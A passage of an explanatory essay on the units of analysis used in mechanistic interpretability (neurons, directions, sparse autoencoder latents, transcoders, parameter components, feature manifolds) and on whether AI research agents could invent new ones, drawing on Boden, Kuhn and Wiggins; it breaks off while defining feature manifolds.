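# Whether AI research agents can invent new units of analysis for neural networks

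## Neurons, directions, features and the other units researchers have used

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Developers design the training procedure but do not choose the weights, and they can almost never say what a given weight is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out by studying what happens inside a trained network. They first have to choose a unit of analysis, which is the kind of part they will divide the network into. They have used at least six: neurons, directions, the latents of sparse autoencoders, the latents of transcoders, parameter components and feature manifolds. Language models can now carry out long pieces of research themselves, so it has become reasonable to ask whether they could invent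 a new unit.

Anyone with a computer can predict everything a network will do by running it with its full set of weights, but the weights explain very little because nobody can hold millions of numbers in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual way around this problem as three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. When a test fails, the hypothesis may be wrong or the researcher may have divided the network badly, and the failure alone does not show which.

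### Neurons and layers

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. A layer is a stage of processing that reads these lists and adds to their numbers. It consists of attention heads, which carry information from one token's list to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately.

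The neurons are in the MLP. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, inputs of 1 and 0.5 give a total of 1, so it outputs 1. Inputs of 0 and 1 give −1.5, so it outputs 0. The output is called the neuron's activation. The list of activations of all the neurons in a layer for one token is an activation vector, usually called $h$. With 512 neurons, $h$ is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers also record the running list between layers and treat it as an activation vector.

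The neuron is the obvious unit because it is part of the architecture, so researchers don't have to fit anything to find it. It sometimes works well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

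A researcher who uses only neurons as units of analysis assumes that each neuron detects one thing. This assumption misses anything the network represents jointly across several neurons. It also fits poorly with polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that look unrelated to an observer. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

### Directions and features

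A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, treated as a single unit. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with three neurons. A researcher collects the activation vectors that occur when the network processes text about cats, averages them, and gets something like (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from the origin through that point is a candidate "cat" direction. To score a new activation vector, such as (0.4, 0.9, 0.2), the researcher projects it onto the line, which gives about 0.45. The second neuron is very active but contributes nothing to the score because its weight is zero. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

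Olah and colleagues use "feature" for the direction itself, as does much of the later literature. It helps to distinguish the feature, which is the property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as "this text is about cats", from the direction, which is a proposal about where in the activations to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets a fairly demanding standard for such proposals. The structure's activation must predict when the concept is present, and raising or suppressing that activation must change the network's behaviour accordingly.

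Researchers who analyse a network by directions assume that an activation vector is roughly a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. There can be more directions than neurons if the directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. The averaging in the cat example starts from a concept and contexts that a researcher chose, so it leaves out anything the researcher did not think to look for. If the network represents cats as pets and cats in biology along different directions, a direction built from one kind of text may miss the other.

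### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns a long list of directions from the activations, with no concepts chosen beforehand. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats the task as sparse dictionary learning, an older problem in signal processing. The entries in the learned dictionary are the SAE's latents.

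An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a vector $z$ with one number for each latent:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e\,(h - b) + b_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $b$ and $b_e$ are learned biases. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Each latent $f$ has a fixed direction $d_f$ of length 1, and $z_f$ is the amount of that direction the SAE adds for this input. The length has to be fixed because the SAE could otherwise shrink every $z_f$ and lengthen every $d_f$ to compensate, which would look like an improvement but leave each product $z_f d_f$ the same.

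Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_f |z_f|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the latents and so pushes most of them to zero, which is what "sparse" means here. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them, and the two ends of the scale are both useless. With $\lambda$ at zero, an SAE trained on ReLU neurons could assign one latent to each neuron and copy $h$ perfectly, which would return the neurons under new names. With a very large $\lambda$, every latent stays at zero and the reconstruction is the constant $b$, whatever the input.

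Between these extremes, the researcher has to choose. The penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active, so some later designs drop it and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input. This sets the sparsity directly, but the researcher still has to pick $k$, which Barez and colleagues say is usually between 32 and 150. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a single measure of how good a dictionary was and did not find a satisfactory one. They relied on a mixture of reconstruction error, counts of how often latents fired, tests on small networks whose contents they knew, and their own reading of the latents.

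Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their main example, from a dictionary of 4,096 latents, is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. No neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way; the one whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They say they picked such cases for ease of analysis, so the figures describe a better-than-average latent.

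On this view, a layer's activation is the sum of a few separate latents from a large vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether the network really consists of these latents or whether they are a convenient description after the fact. Either way, the equations treat each latent as independent and leave out relations between latents, such as order or closeness. They also describe activations at one point in the network but not the computation that produced them.

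### Transcoders

A transcoder keeps nearly all of the SAE's machinery and changes the target. The encoder reads $h^{\mathrm{in}}$, the vector that goes into an MLP, and the decoder has to predict $h^{\mathrm{out}}$, the vector that comes out:

$$h^{\mathrm{out}} \approx b_{\mathrm{out}} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,h^{\mathrm{in}} + b_{\mathrm{in}}\big)$$

The penalty on $z$ stays the same. An SAE latent represents what is present at a given point, while a transcoder latent pairs a condition on the input with an addition to the output. For example, a hypothetical latent might respond when the incoming vector represents the name "Paris" and add a direction that represents France. The unit is now a step of computation, and using it assumes that an MLP consists of many such steps, few of which matter for any one token.

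Transcoders replace only the MLPs, so they leave out attention. They also only imitate the MLPs, sometimes loosely, and a transcoder latent does not correspond to any particular weights in the original network. Barez and colleagues describe a test on an 18-layer transformer in which researchers replaced all the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, a variant whose latents can write to every later layer. The altered model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for a single prompt, but only by freezing the attention patterns recorded from the original and adding back the remaining error.

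### Parameter components

Apart from neurons, the units so far come from fitting something to activations. A parameter component is instead a piece of the weights. Each component is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network, and the components add up to the network's full weight vector.

Any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the definition needs conditions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) requires that the components sum to the network's weights, that each be as simple as possible, and that as few as possible be needed on any given input. A component is unimportant for an input if deleting it, wholly or partly and in any combination with other unimportant components, doesn't change the output. Checking every combination is impossible, so the method deletes random amounts of the unimportant components during training.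 The later method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for the deletions that change the output most, which is a harder test to pass.

In practice both methods work on one weight matrix $W$ at a time and write it as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each term is a subcomponent, which measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is present in its input and writes a proportional amount of the direction $U_c$. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The 2026 paper describes one subcomponent, in the attention weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, that is active on certain copula verbs (linking verbs such as "is"). It and a second subcomponent together detect "it" followed by such a verb.

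Researchers who use this unit think that a network consists of mechanisms and that each input uses only a few of them. Bushnaq and colleagues assume the second part because, they argue, a network without it could not be divided into functional parts at all. They also concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy examples. A component shows which directions a piece of the weights reads and writes, but someone still has to work out what those directions represent. The largest network in the two papers is far smaller than a commercial language model.

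### Feature manifolds

Separate directions are an awkward way to represent properties that come in degrees or in an order. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space that represents such a property as a whole. The standard example is the days of the week, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports lie around a circle in the language model Mistral 7B. The introduction to *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes how a model can then work out what day comes five days after Friday by rotating the circle. That paper adds a two-dimensional case, a sphere on which stars and constellations are arranged according to their positions in the night sky.

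The same part of a network can look quite different when described in different units. For example, a model has to keep count of the characters so far to decide where to break a line of fixed-width text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces this count to a curve within a six-dimensional part of the activation space. An SAE-style dictionary describes the same curve with ten latents, about two of which are active for most counts. The sum of the active latents follows the curve closely, with slight kinks. Neither description is wrong, but the list of latents doesn't itself show that they are parts of one curve.

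Researchers dispute how far manifolds should count as continuous, even for the days of the week. The 2024 paper found nothing between adjacent days for ordinary weekday text, though phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) measured the model's sensitivity at points along the circle and found it higher between the days than at them. This pattern repeats seven times around the circle, which fits seven discrete states. On this account, the days form a ring, but the points between them don't represent anything. The character count looks like a safer example of a continuous quantity because it has many values that are close together. Each of these papers examines only one or a few quantities, whereas an SAE produces an inventory for a whole layer. A manifold's shape in activation space also doesn't by itself show which weights use it.

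### AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, runs and interprets experiments over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a program that reads another network's activations. Suppose a user gives an agent the Arabic-script latent without its label and asks what it stands for. The agent fetches the passages on which the latent is most active, sees Arabic in them, and first guesses "Arabic language". It then writes test passages in several languages, runs the network on them, and finds that the latent also fires on Farsi and Urdu, so it changes the label to "Arabic script". Next it sets the latent to zero and checks whether the network gets worse at predicting Arabic characters, an effect that Bricken and colleagues found. An agent can use each result to choose the next experiment, whereas simpler labelling pipelines follow fixed steps, collecting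 the most activating passages and inferring a concept from them.

If the agent is given all 4,096 latents, it may label most of them well. It will also find, as Bricken and colleagues reported, that the Arabic-script latent fails to fire on some instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and that another latent fires there instead. The agent can handle this by writing two more careful labels. A person looking at the same result might conclude that latents are the wrong thing to label, and propose splitting the weights instead or looking for a surface on which both latents lie. Both responses fit the observation, but only the person's changes the unit of analysis. The question is whether an AI research agent could make a good proposal of that kind when nobody has supplied the new unit in advance.

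## What would count as inventing a unit

An agent that labels 4,096 latents is clearly doing something different from one that proposes replacing latents, but most research falls between the two. A frame is a unit of analysis together with the methods and scores that depend on it. For SAEs, the frame is the latents, the practice of labelling them from the passages that activate them, and the scores for reconstruction and sparsity. The table below orders research moves by how much of the existing frame they leave unchanged.

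| Move | Example | Effect on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Run a known method | Train a standard SAE on a new language model and label its latents | None |
| Tune it | Try other values of λ or k, or a larger dictionary | None |
| Combine known methods | Trace circuits (groups of parts that work together) using SAE latents as the parts | Usually none |
| Change what is optimised | Train the dictionary to predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input | Replaces a score, and sometimes the unit |
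| Propose a new kind of part | Split the weights instead of the activations | Replaces the unit, and most of the methods and scores with it |

Changes to the training objective are the hard ones to classify. Replacing an SAE's sparsity penalty with a fixed number $k$ of active latents kept the same kind of latent, while changing the training target produced transcoders.

A researcher can also switch to a unit that already exists. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey, compares whole layers, neurons and subspaces as places to intervene in a network, and finds that they differ mainly in how fine-grained and how numerous they are. An agent that switches from neurons to subspaces for those reasons may be making a good choice, but it has not invented a unit.

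### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own, mostly unwritten, rules. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules. Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, dropped the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms when he proposed that benzene is a ring, and chemists spent many years exploring the space he opened. In her 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, Boden describes the deepest cases of creativity as thinking something that one's conceptual spaces had ruled out.

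Running and tuning a method look like exploration, and proposing a new kind of part looks like transformation. But Boden thought combination, rather than transformation, was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for computers, because a program needs broad knowledge to judge which combinations are worth having. Language models have far more of that knowledge than any program had in 2009, so her ranking may no longer hold. She also concedes that exploration and transformation have no clear boundary, since any rule change, however trivial, makes something new possible. Doubling the size of an SAE's dictionary is one such change. Boden would probably call it tweaking, but she leaves such cases to judgement.

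*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) makes the scheme more precise by separating the rules that define what belongs in the space, the rules a particular creator follows to search it, and the rules for judging which results are valuable. For an SAE, the first set might require an explanation to be a sparse sum of directions, the second would be the training procedure, and the third would include reconstruction error. Tuning then changes the search rules, while proposing a new kind of part changes the rules that define the space.

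Wiggins notes that Kekulé's proposal didn't change the third set, because chemists still asked whether a structure explained the chemical data. Interpretability researchers often lack such a fixed standard. Neurons reconstruct a layer's activations perfectly by definition, so reconstruction error only became informative once researchers had SAEs. A new unit is harder to compare with its predecessor when researchers introduce it with its own metric. Wiggins also notes that a difficult discovery inside an existing space can matter more than a transformation that adds one dull idea, so a higher place in the table doesn't mean better research.

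### Kuhn's normal and revolutionary science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn describes most research as normal science, in which scientists accept a paradigm, measure the facts that are important under it, compare its predictions with observation, and fill in its details. In a revolution they replace the paradigm, and its theory, methods and standards of success tend to change together. For this reason, "frame" here includes methods and scores as well as the unit.

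The comparison fits badly in some respects, because Kuhn thought the differences between successive paradigms were irreconcilable, whereas interpretability researchers use neurons, latents and parameter components side by side. His later account, *The Road Since Structure* (1990), fits interpretability better. It describes a revolution as a local change in a science's categories that usually leaves more specialties than before.

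It is also unclear how broad a paradigm is. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the older study of neural networks as models of the mind). He sees two "waves" within that paradigm, the first centred on neurons and the second on sparse dictionaries. On this account, the move to SAEs was a small revolution within interpretability but ordinary work by the standards of neuroscience. Sharkey accepts that the choice between these two viewpoints is subjective.

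Kuhn also describes communities over years or decades. He compares revolutions to the formation of new species, which biologists can often identify only some time afterwards. His account is therefore little help in judging whether an agent has recently done something new.

*Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) combines ideas from Boden and Kuhn in a graph. Each node is an assumption or rule, and each arrow points from a node to one it depends on. An axiom is a node that depends on nothing. A node's transformative potential is the number of nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Suppose "activations are sparse sums of directions" is an axiom, "label a latent from the passages that activate it" depends on it, and "this latent means Arabic script" depends on the labelling rule. The axiom scores 2, the labelling rule 1 and the label 0.

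Schapiro and colleagues prove that the highest score always belongs to an axiom. Any rule that isn't an axiom depends on another node, and that node's dependents include the rule and everything that depends on it. The result follows almost directly from the definitions. The score measures how much a change would disturb, which may have little to do with whether the change is an improvement. They think the model suits formal fields such as mathematics best. Still, the model replaces Boden's blurred boundary with a matter of degree.

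### Criteria for a new unit

Kuhn's later work suggests asking whether the old vocabulary can express the new unit. He borrows an example from linguistics, the sentence "the cat sat on the mat," which has no exact French equivalent. In each situation where it is true, a French speaker can find a true sentence using *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, but no single French sentence is true in all of those situations and no others. Similarly, no single neuron picks out the same passages as the Arabic-script latent.

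Taken literally, this criterion would rule out every unit, because anything in a network can be written as a formula in its weights. A better criterion is how much the restatement loses. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some units that influence a model's behaviour are products of two vectors: a filler, such as a name, and a role, such as the subject of a sentence. A network that only added directions for "Anna", "Ben", "subject" and "object" would get the same total for "Anna saw Ben" and "Ben saw Anna". Multiplying each name by its role before adding gives the two sentences different totals. A researcher who has only directions could assign one to each pairing, but 100 names and 5 roles would need 500 directions instead of 105 vectors, and the list would not show that all the "Anna" entries have something in common.

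A new unit should also change which experiments make sense. Kuhn's example is Charles Coulomb, who built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges because he already thought that particles of electric fluid acted on each other at a distance. Earlier investigators using ordinary pan balances had found no simple regularity. In interpretability, a researcher who thinks the days of the week lie on a curve can test what the points between two days do, whereas a list of independent latents has no such points. This criterion is fairly easy to apply, since one can ask the proposer to name an experiment. But it is too broad, because a better tool for deleting parts of a network also allows new experiments without introducing a new unit.

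The unit should also explain something that the old one did not. The blog post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* imagines an observer studying a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separated gases mix. The quantity behaves like entropy, but the observer lacks that concept and concludes that the quantity must be polysemantic. Finding the concept that unifies the two cases would be a clear success, but most cases are less clear. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so fitting the existing data can't settle which division is right. Whoever proposes a unit should therefore use it to predict something that played no part in its design.

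The proposer should also list anything the old units explained that the new one does not. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a supposed substance that made things combustible, could explain why the metals resemble one another. Chemists lost that explanation when they adopted Antoine Lavoisier's theory, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not count the loss against it.

Adoption by other researchers is weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a shift in the field from neurons towards other units, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and nodes in circuits, each with different assumptions, so they agree more on the word than on the unit. Adoption also comes late and depends on who makes the proposal. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries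 reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands. An agent's unit could be new and good before anyone uses it.

Accurate prediction isn't enough to make a unit that no person can read count as an invention, since the full network already gives accurate predictions. Sharkey favours minimum description length, a standard that needs no human reader and selects the division giving the shortest description of how the network works on its training data. It seems reasonable to count an unreadable unit as an invention if it shortens that description and lets other people correctly predict the effects of an intervention. The unit would not yet have explained anything to a person, but people might learn to read it, as physicists did with entropy.

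Loss under restatement and new experiments are evidence that a unit is new. Explanation and adoption say more about whether it is any good.

### Hard cases

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once and requires each one to reconstruct the activations by itself. This is meant to stop general latents from splitting into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Researchers can still state every claim about its latents in the vocabulary of ordinary SAEs, and they run much the same experiments on them, so it improves an existing unit rather than inventing a new one.

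Turning an SAE into a transcoder takes a similarly small edit to the training code, but the transcoder meets the criteria much better. To restate a claim about one of its latents in terms of SAE latents, a researcher would need two SAEs, one on each side of the MLP, and some account of how their latents connect. Researchers can also use a transcoder to trace a computation through the MLP. The transcoder latent therefore counts as a new unit, even though it is made almost entirely from old parts.

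Crosscoders come closer to being a new unit. One crosscoder latent spans several layers, or two different models, and has a separate direction in each. Replacing it with a list of ordinary latents, one per layer, would lose the claim that they are all the same thing. Crosscoders also allow a new kind of experiment, which compares two models by the latents that only one of them uses. But they still treat activations as sparse sums of directions. They change which layers or models a latent covers more than they change what a latent is, so "extension" is probably a better word than "invention".

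In a comment on Sharkey's essay, Adam Shai applied a version of the restatement test to parameter components. He rewrote the essay's case for them with "activation decomposition" in place of "parameter decomposition". The passage still read well, and he asked why decomposing parameters was so different. Sharkey replied that he had not called the method a new paradigm, and that it would naturally resemble the ideas whose problems it was designed to solve. But Shai's substitution fails for one part of Sharkey's argument. Parameter components must add up to the network's weights, which limits how finely anyone can split them, while an SAE's dictionary can be as large as its designer likes. That constraint is a good reason to treat the component as a different unit.

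Some researchers argued in 2026 for returning from features to neurons. This would change the frame without adding a unit, so an agent that made a convincing case for it would deserve credit for the argument but not for inventing a unit. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how the two might be compared, since it judges neurons and features by one criterion. Kuhn describes a similar reversion in physics, which he does not consider a retrogression. Seventeenth-century scientists had rejected innate tendencies as explanations, but by the middle of the eighteenth century most accepted gravity as innate.

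Rediscovery is the hardest case to judge, for people as well as agents. Sharkey traces sparse dictionary learning to work in computational neuroscience from the 1990s, well before interpretability researchers took it up. Boden calls an idea P-creative if it is new to whoever had it, and H-creative if nobody had it before. By the H-creative standard, the people who brought sparse dictionaries into interpretability imported a unit more than they invented one. Language models are trained on so much text that even P-creativity is hard to establish for them. Anyone who credits an agent with a new unit should first check whether it already exists in neighbouring fields.

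### The objection that everything is search

Wiggins's work suggests a more general objection. He imagines a universe of all possible ideas, in which any conceptual space is a subset. Changing the rules that define the subset is itself a search over sets of rules, so transformation is exploration at a higher level. People have written a program to find each unit described so far, so an agent that writes programs is already searching a space that contains all of those units, along with any others that a program could find. On this view, there is no real difference between using a frame and changing it.

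Boden answers that exploration leaves the initial rules alone, while transformation changes some of them. That is true, but the distinction depends on which rules one calls initial. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) accepts this and concludes that one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point. It then matters who specified the space at that point. If a person gives an agent a menu of six units and asks for the best, the agent has $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of choice, or fewer than three yes-or-no decisions. If the person supplies only a network and a programming language, the space still contains the answer, but the person has done almost none of the work of finding it. Both agents are searching, but only the second could be credited with inventing the unit.

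The score can also limit what an agent invents. If a person writes a score that rewards only sparse reconstruction of activations, even an agent free to write any program would tend to return better SAEs, like an agent that redesigns an SAE's encoder against a fixed objective. A language model's training text also narrows its search, but human researchers learned from their predecessors too, so this alone can't disqualify an agent.

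Credit for inventing a unit also depends on who recognises the result. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, to evolve electronic oscillators in real hardware. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had specified a radio, and the result depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in. The algorithm kept the circuit because it oscillated, and the researchers worked out afterwards what it was. Wiggins would call this serendipitous, because he requires a creator to be in some sense aware of the rules it is changing. An agent that left a new kind of part in its code without remarking on it would be in the same position as the genetic algorithm. To earn the credit, it would have to point out the part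 and say what researchers could now test with it.

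## Findings that the old units could not explain

Researchers have left a fairly good record of how they arrived at each unit. In most cases, someone had already reported a result that the existing units did not predict and could not easily explain. A year or more usually passed before anyone proposed a new unit, and the work researchers did in that time gives some idea of what an agent would have to do.

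### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers knew about the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars before 2020. Olah and colleagues refer readers to an earlier article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), for a fuller discussion of it. They considered the possibility that the neuron detects something cats and cars have in common, and rejected it. Images generated to excite the neuron as strongly as possible contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared shape. (Other researchers reopened the case in 2026.)

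Olah and colleagues wanted to explain the network by reading the weights between neurons, but polysemantic neurons made this difficult. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them covers 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, no neuron detected only cars, but several neurons that mostly detected dogs each carried part of the car signal. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They proposed that features correspond to directions in activation space, which explains a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars as one that takes part in several directions at once.

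The idea of a direction was much older than this use of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Paul Smolensky with pointing out in 1986 that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons. Researchers had also found meaningful directions in word vectors by 2013. In 2020 directions explained a particular anomaly, but Olah and colleagues had no general way of finding them and mostly went on studying single neurons. They hoped that someone would "unfold" polysemantic neurons into pure ones, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

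### From directions to a learned dictionary

*Towards Monosemanticity* followed earlier work in which the same team showed, in small constructed networks, that superposition can arise during training. The team first trained networks to keep very few neurons active at once. This removed superposition, but many of the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain the failure with an example that needs only one neuron. Suppose four inputs, A, B, C and D, never occur together, are equally common, and each call for a different next token. The neuron can only be on or off. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is

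$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron activates for both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, and its loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though this model has no superposition.

Bricken and colleagues turned next to sparse dictionary learning, also an old tool, which others had already applied to language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* cites 2021 work by Yun and colleagues that learned one dictionary for all the layers of a model. Bricken and colleagues had trouble with overfitting when they used the classic algorithms, and they worried that these algorithms might be powerful enough to recover directions from the activations that the network itself cannot read. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE has much the same structure as an MLP layer,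 so it should be about as good as the network at picking out features, and it can learn from far more data. They trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors and found that more data made the latents look sharper.

One member of the team then rated 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons, using the same rubric for both and without knowing which were which. The ranges ran from weak to strong activation because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only the passages that activate them most strongly. The rubric covered the rater's confidence in an explanation and how well it fitted both the passages and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. The team regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, and the median range for latents scored 12.

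A test using the language model Claude also ranked latents above neurons. Claude wrote an explanation of each part, then used it to predict which tokens the part would promote, choosing between real and random ones. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These results are good evidence that people and language models find latents easier to label than neurons, but weaker evidence that latents are the right parts. The rater belonged to the team, and the rubric gave higher scores to parts with one specific meaning, which is what the team expected of a good part. The team also measured how much of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions survived when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The dictionary of 4,096 latents kept 79%, and one of 131,072 kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues say these percentages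 may be misleading, because a long tail of rare features could account for the rest.

### Trouble with SAEs

The same paper reported an anomaly for the new unit. When the researchers trained a larger dictionary, one latent tended to become several, which they called feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing data as text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Another dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Latents for mathematical and scientific text sometimes merged as well as split, so the pattern was not a simple branching.

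Bricken and colleagues found splitting encouraging. They conjectured that the network has a fixed set of true features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster. If so, the number of latents the researcher chooses matters less. But splitting also fits the view that the number of parts depends on the researcher's settings, and nobody had an independent count of the true features to compare with the number of latents.

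A related fault is absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some of its own cases because a narrower latent fires on them instead. The Arabic-script latent's failure on some instances of "al-" looks like an example. Arora and colleagues list splitting and absorption as causes of polysemantic latents, though SAEs were meant to remove polysemanticity. They also object that an SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation. Researchers who trace circuits through SAE latents often include this remainder as an "error" node, so a circuit can depend on something that nobody can interpret.

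Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, questioned automated interpretability scores. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters and made versions with random weights, including one that replaced every weight with noise of the same average and spread as the trained weights. They trained SAEs on all the versions, sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and had a language model explain them. They then tested whether a model using an explanation could tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

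In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and their reconstruction scores were also similar. In a control where each token got fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the explanations did little better than chance, so the test could produce low scores.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many distinct tokens each latent responded to. In the random networks, latents tended to fire on one token or a few. In the trained networks, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The scores were probably high because "fires on the word *span*" is easy to explain and check, whether or not the network computes anything with it.

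Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. In the shuffled model they saw the single-token latents, could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training had produced richer structure. Heap and colleagues agree that the scores separate random from trained networks when the networks are small, so the 2023 control was easy to pass on a one-layer model. The later result shows that a high average score cannot establish that the parts are real. It does not prove that SAE latents mean nothing, since Bricken and colleagues also changed individual latents and got the effects they expected.

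Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers decided in 2025 to give SAEs a lower priority. Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often beat sparse dictionaries at practical tasks such as steering a model. Other groups have kept using SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of preliminary results, includes a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. So far, there is much better evidence that SAEs can find candidate features than that their latents are the parts a network is made of.

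### Transcoders

It is harder to find an anomaly behind the transcoder. It addresses a limitation that Bricken and colleagues had already acknowledged. They trained their SAE only on activations and held out each latent's effects on the model's output as a check. This mattered little in their one-layer model, because the output follows almost directly from the MLP, so anyone could read a latent both as a condition on the input and as a push towards certain next tokens.

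In a deeper network, more MLPs lie between a latent and the output, and an SAE does not explain what they do. Arora and colleagues credit both Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues with introducing transcoders in 2024, about a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model answers a two-step question, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

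### Circles and curves

Several groups saw circular representations before anyone treated the circle as a unit. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times, arranged numbers in circles when they generalised well. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network uses a circle to add. Yedidia found that GPT-2 stores the positions of tokens along a helix, and Bricken and colleagues speculated about feature manifolds in the same year. Researchers had reasons to set these findings aside, since the arithmetic networks were tiny and did only one task, and the helix concerned token positions rather than the meaning of text.

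In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues supplied a definition that covered more than one case. Any pair of numbers can be plotted as a point on a plane, so they needed to say when the pair is really one feature. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two quantities that are independent, or into two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a map position is reducible. A day on a circle of radius 1 satisfies

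$$x^2 + y^2 = 1$$

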